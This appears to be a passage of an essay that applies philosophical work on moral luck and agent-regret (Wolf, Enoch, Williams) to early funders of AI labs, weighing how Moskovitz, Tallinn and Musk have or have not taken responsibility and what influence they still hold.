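Sussman's *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014) raises the puzzle of why a blameless person would feel something like self-reproach, using the example of a sober, attentive driver keeping to a safe speed. Susan Wolf's *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) uses the familiar pair of drivers who have both neglected their brakes. The one who kills a child has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and wants to help the family. The other reads about the accident the next morning, realises that it could have been him, and books a brake repair at once, but drives that same day without any trouble.

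Wolf finds it hard to deny that the two drivers are equally blameworthy. But she would be appalled if the driver who killed the child reacted as calmly as the other one, and she would worry about the other driver's mental balance if he had the nightmares. She agrees with Williams that friends should comfort the unlucky driver by pointing out how much was luck, but she thinks he ought to feel bad enough to need comforting.

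Wolf attributes this to a virtue that decent people have but that has no name. *Being Moved* describes it as a willingness to take responsibility for more than one is "rationally on the hook for". Suppose a dinner guest leans on a table, a leg gives way and her host's vase breaks. A decent guest offers to replace the vase, even though the table was faulty and her host could not fairly demand a replacement. If she blamed the carpenter instead, she would be right, but her host might think less of her.

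David Enoch, who argued with Marmor that results don't affect blame, reaches a similar conclusion in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011). He distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. Enoch thinks a person can, by an act of will, make herself responsible for things she was not responsible for before, such as what her child or country has done or the unforeseen results of her own actions. In his view, she sometimes has a moral duty to do this. He therefore agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate, but thinks Williams drew the wrong conclusions from it.

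An obvious objection is that such feelings may be admirable without showing that the person who has them is guilty of anything. Agent-regret seems to be evidence of a person's character, not of what she is to blame for. A driver who accidentally killed a child and shrugged it off would show that he was callous. But he was presumably just as callous before the accident, and his callousness would not make it his fault.

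The objection is right, and neither Wolf nor Enoch needs to deny it. So critics should not treat a funder's distress as a confession, or her calm as a sign that she did nothing wrong. She still ought to make amends, just as the guest ought to offer to replace the vase.

The lorry driver certainly killed someone, but much of the harm people fear from AI has not happened, and the funders' share in it is uncertain. A funder could spend years grieving over a catastrophe that never comes. While the harm has not happened, taking responsibility mostly means trying to prevent it.

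### A second decision

Suppose a woman checks the forecast and lights a campfire on a damp, still evening. Two hours later the wind rises unexpectedly and blows sparks towards dry grass. If she goes to bed without using the bucket of water beside her, she is to blame for that, however careful she was when she lit the fire. We can say so before we know whether the forest burned.

When a funder comes to believe that her lab is dangerous, what she does next is a new choice made with new knowledge. A critic can judge that choice by what she knew when she made it, without settling whether luck affects blame. Even a blameless investment in 2010 would not excuse her for being careless in 2026, and she can still act well now if the investment was careless.

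This choice is also easier to judge fairly than the original one. To assess an investment in DeepMind, critics have to reconstruct what seemed likely sixteen years ago, and hindsight may distort their answer. Funders' current beliefs are recorded and dated before anyone knows the outcome. If a funder says that AI may soon kill everyone, a critic can ask whether she acts as if she believes it.

In *Moral Entanglement*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze separates three meanings of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A funder who thinks her investment was sensible can honestly refuse to accept fault and still assume obligations and meet them.

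### Moskovitz

Dustin Moskovitz's statement of November 2026 defended his motive and criticised the result. He said that he and Cari Tuna had invested to promote safety, but that AI was moving too fast and "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." According to the *New York Times* report that Matrice Jacobine quotes, he was worried and had already fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, so Anthropic was the second lab to disappoint him.

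Moskovitz sounded unhappy with what Anthropic had become, but he did not say that he regretted investing or that he had misjudged anything. He may have been honest in saying neither. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune the company had tried to start a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety. If it has succeeded, Moskovitz's money did some of what he wanted.

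Others were much harsher. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

Moskovitz and Tuna's decision to move their shares into a non-profit is better evidence of taking responsibility than the statement is. It cost them billions of dollars, and they made it in early 2025, well before the criticism that surrounded the public offering. But the transfer did nothing to slow Anthropic. Their spokesman also declined to name the non-profit, so outsiders cannot check what it does with the shares or whether its plans depend on Anthropic's share price.

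### Tallinn

Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn called for a moratorium on developing frontier models, though he would let people keep using the current ones, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) reports that he told the BBC in December 2026 that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people kept AI under control. He said AI is helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop."

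Tallinn also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Investors rarely praise a government for blocking their own company's product. The BBC noted, however, that some people think the biggest developers want rules to protect their lead. A moratorium that left current models in use would let Anthropic keep selling Claude while preventing newcomers from training a rival. But it would also stop Anthropic from training the successors its investors are paying for, so self-interest does not explain Tallinn's view very well.

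None of these remarks expresses regret about funding Anthropic or admits that it was a mistake. In April, Tallinn told Steve Hsu that new labs, including Anthropic, had ruined DeepMind's plan to take the lead and then stop, but he did not mention that he had led Anthropic's first funding round. In an earlier interview, he told Hsu that he tried not to speed up the companies he invested in and was therefore "always like a small investor". That fairly describes his 1% stake in DeepMind, but it is hard to reconcile with leading Anthropic's $124 million round.

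Tallinn's feelings about AI are also unlike the unlucky driver's. He told Hsu that his conscious mind thinks humanity is in a horrible predicament, but his intuitive mind doesn't register the danger, so he doesn't lose sleep. Some friends have told him he would be more effective if he felt more alarmed, and he admitted they were probably right. He was talking about AI in general rather than his investments. Still, he takes more responsibility than someone who lies awake and does nothing, because he has worked on the danger for about seventeen years and helped found the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in 2023.

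### Musk

Elon Musk came closest to saying that he had helped cause the problem. In a July interview, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and that Anthropic then came out of OpenAI. He said this had sped up AI, "which wasn't really my intention". In 2023 he had also claimed that OpenAI would not exist without him (Berger, *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT*, 2023). Together, the two remarks imply that he was one of the main causes of the acceleration.

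Here Musk admits that his plan had an effect he did not want, and so at least that he failed to predict it. He does not admit that he should have predicted it, or express much regret. Williams pointed out that a person can look at his own past action from the outside, as if someone else had done it, and Musk's talk of "knock-on effects" has that tone. He had called himself "a huge idiot" in 2023, but in answer to a question about whether he should have had a larger stake in OpenAI. He was sorry to have lost out, and angry that a non-profit he had funded was making money for other people.

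Musk concluded in July that all roads lead to faster AI, so one can either be sad about it or "join the club". This is a poor argument. His evidence is that founding OpenAI and Anthropic sped up AI. If so, another new lab would probably do the same, which is hardly a reason to start one. He also left out the choices of staying out of the industry, as Wei Dai did when he refused to invest, and campaigning for limits, as Tallinn does.

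Being unable to stop AI is also different from making no difference to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new lab raises the chance of human extinction from 15% to 15.1%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of extra deaths is:

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

Musk could reply that his own lab makes AI safer, or that faster AI is good. He told The Economist that the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all", and that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it. Someone who believes this has little reason to regret speeding AI up. But Musk would need to defend that belief, since acceleration could be inevitable without being good. Whether he acted well in starting xAI depends on what he knew in 2023, when he had already seen what became of OpenAI, his previous counterweight to Google.

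### The influence they have left

Critics can blame funders only for failing to use influence that they have. The table compares the main kinds.

| Funder | Votes and board roles | Public speech | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | Served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board | Asked Anthropic and its rivals to slow down | The biggest funder of AI safety non-profits |
| Tallinn | Turned down a seat on Anthropic's board | Calls for a moratorium | Pays for AI safety work |
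| Musk | No role at OpenAI, but founded a lab of his own | Proposes that labs review one another's models before release | Backs a competing lab |

Tallinn told Hsu that each of Anthropic's stakeholders had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and that he had played no direct part in its decision to hold back its Mythos model. He didn't think he could make any lab do something it didn't want to do. Hsu had earlier asked whether he went to Anthropic's headquarters and told Dario Amodei to stop, and Tallinn said that it wouldn't work. He may be right, but an investor loses very little by asking privately, and it would be useful to report a refusal.

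Refusing to provide more money would achieve even less. Anthropic has just raised over $80 billion from the public, and once it joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares whatever its early backers think. An early funder who sold her stake in protest would mainly pass it to someone else. Her money mattered far more in 2021, when the company had few other offers.

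Speaking publicly is probably the most useful thing Moskovitz and Tallinn can still do. Tallinn thinks a lab that slows down alone just drops out of the race, so he appeals to governments. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reports his view that governments are more aware of the danger than they were but have done little about it. He told Hsu that lobbying had not got far with the current American administration, so he was now trying to build public demand for rules. But he also hoped that Anthropic's restraint over Mythos would relieve the pressure on other labs. If it does, Moskovitz's appeal to the companies could help too, especially if one of them offered to slow down on condition that its rivals did the same.

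Musk has more direct power than either of them, because he can influence how fast his own lab moves and what safety tests it runs. In July he suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every week or two and give competitors early access to new models to check them. That might catch some dangerous flaws, but it would not by itself slow anyone down, and a rival who saw a model early might hurry to match it.

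The early funders can also withdraw their endorsement. If Tallinn or Moskovitz no longer believes that Anthropic is the careful lab, he can say so and explain what changed his mind. He would not have to admit that he was wrong to invest in 2021.
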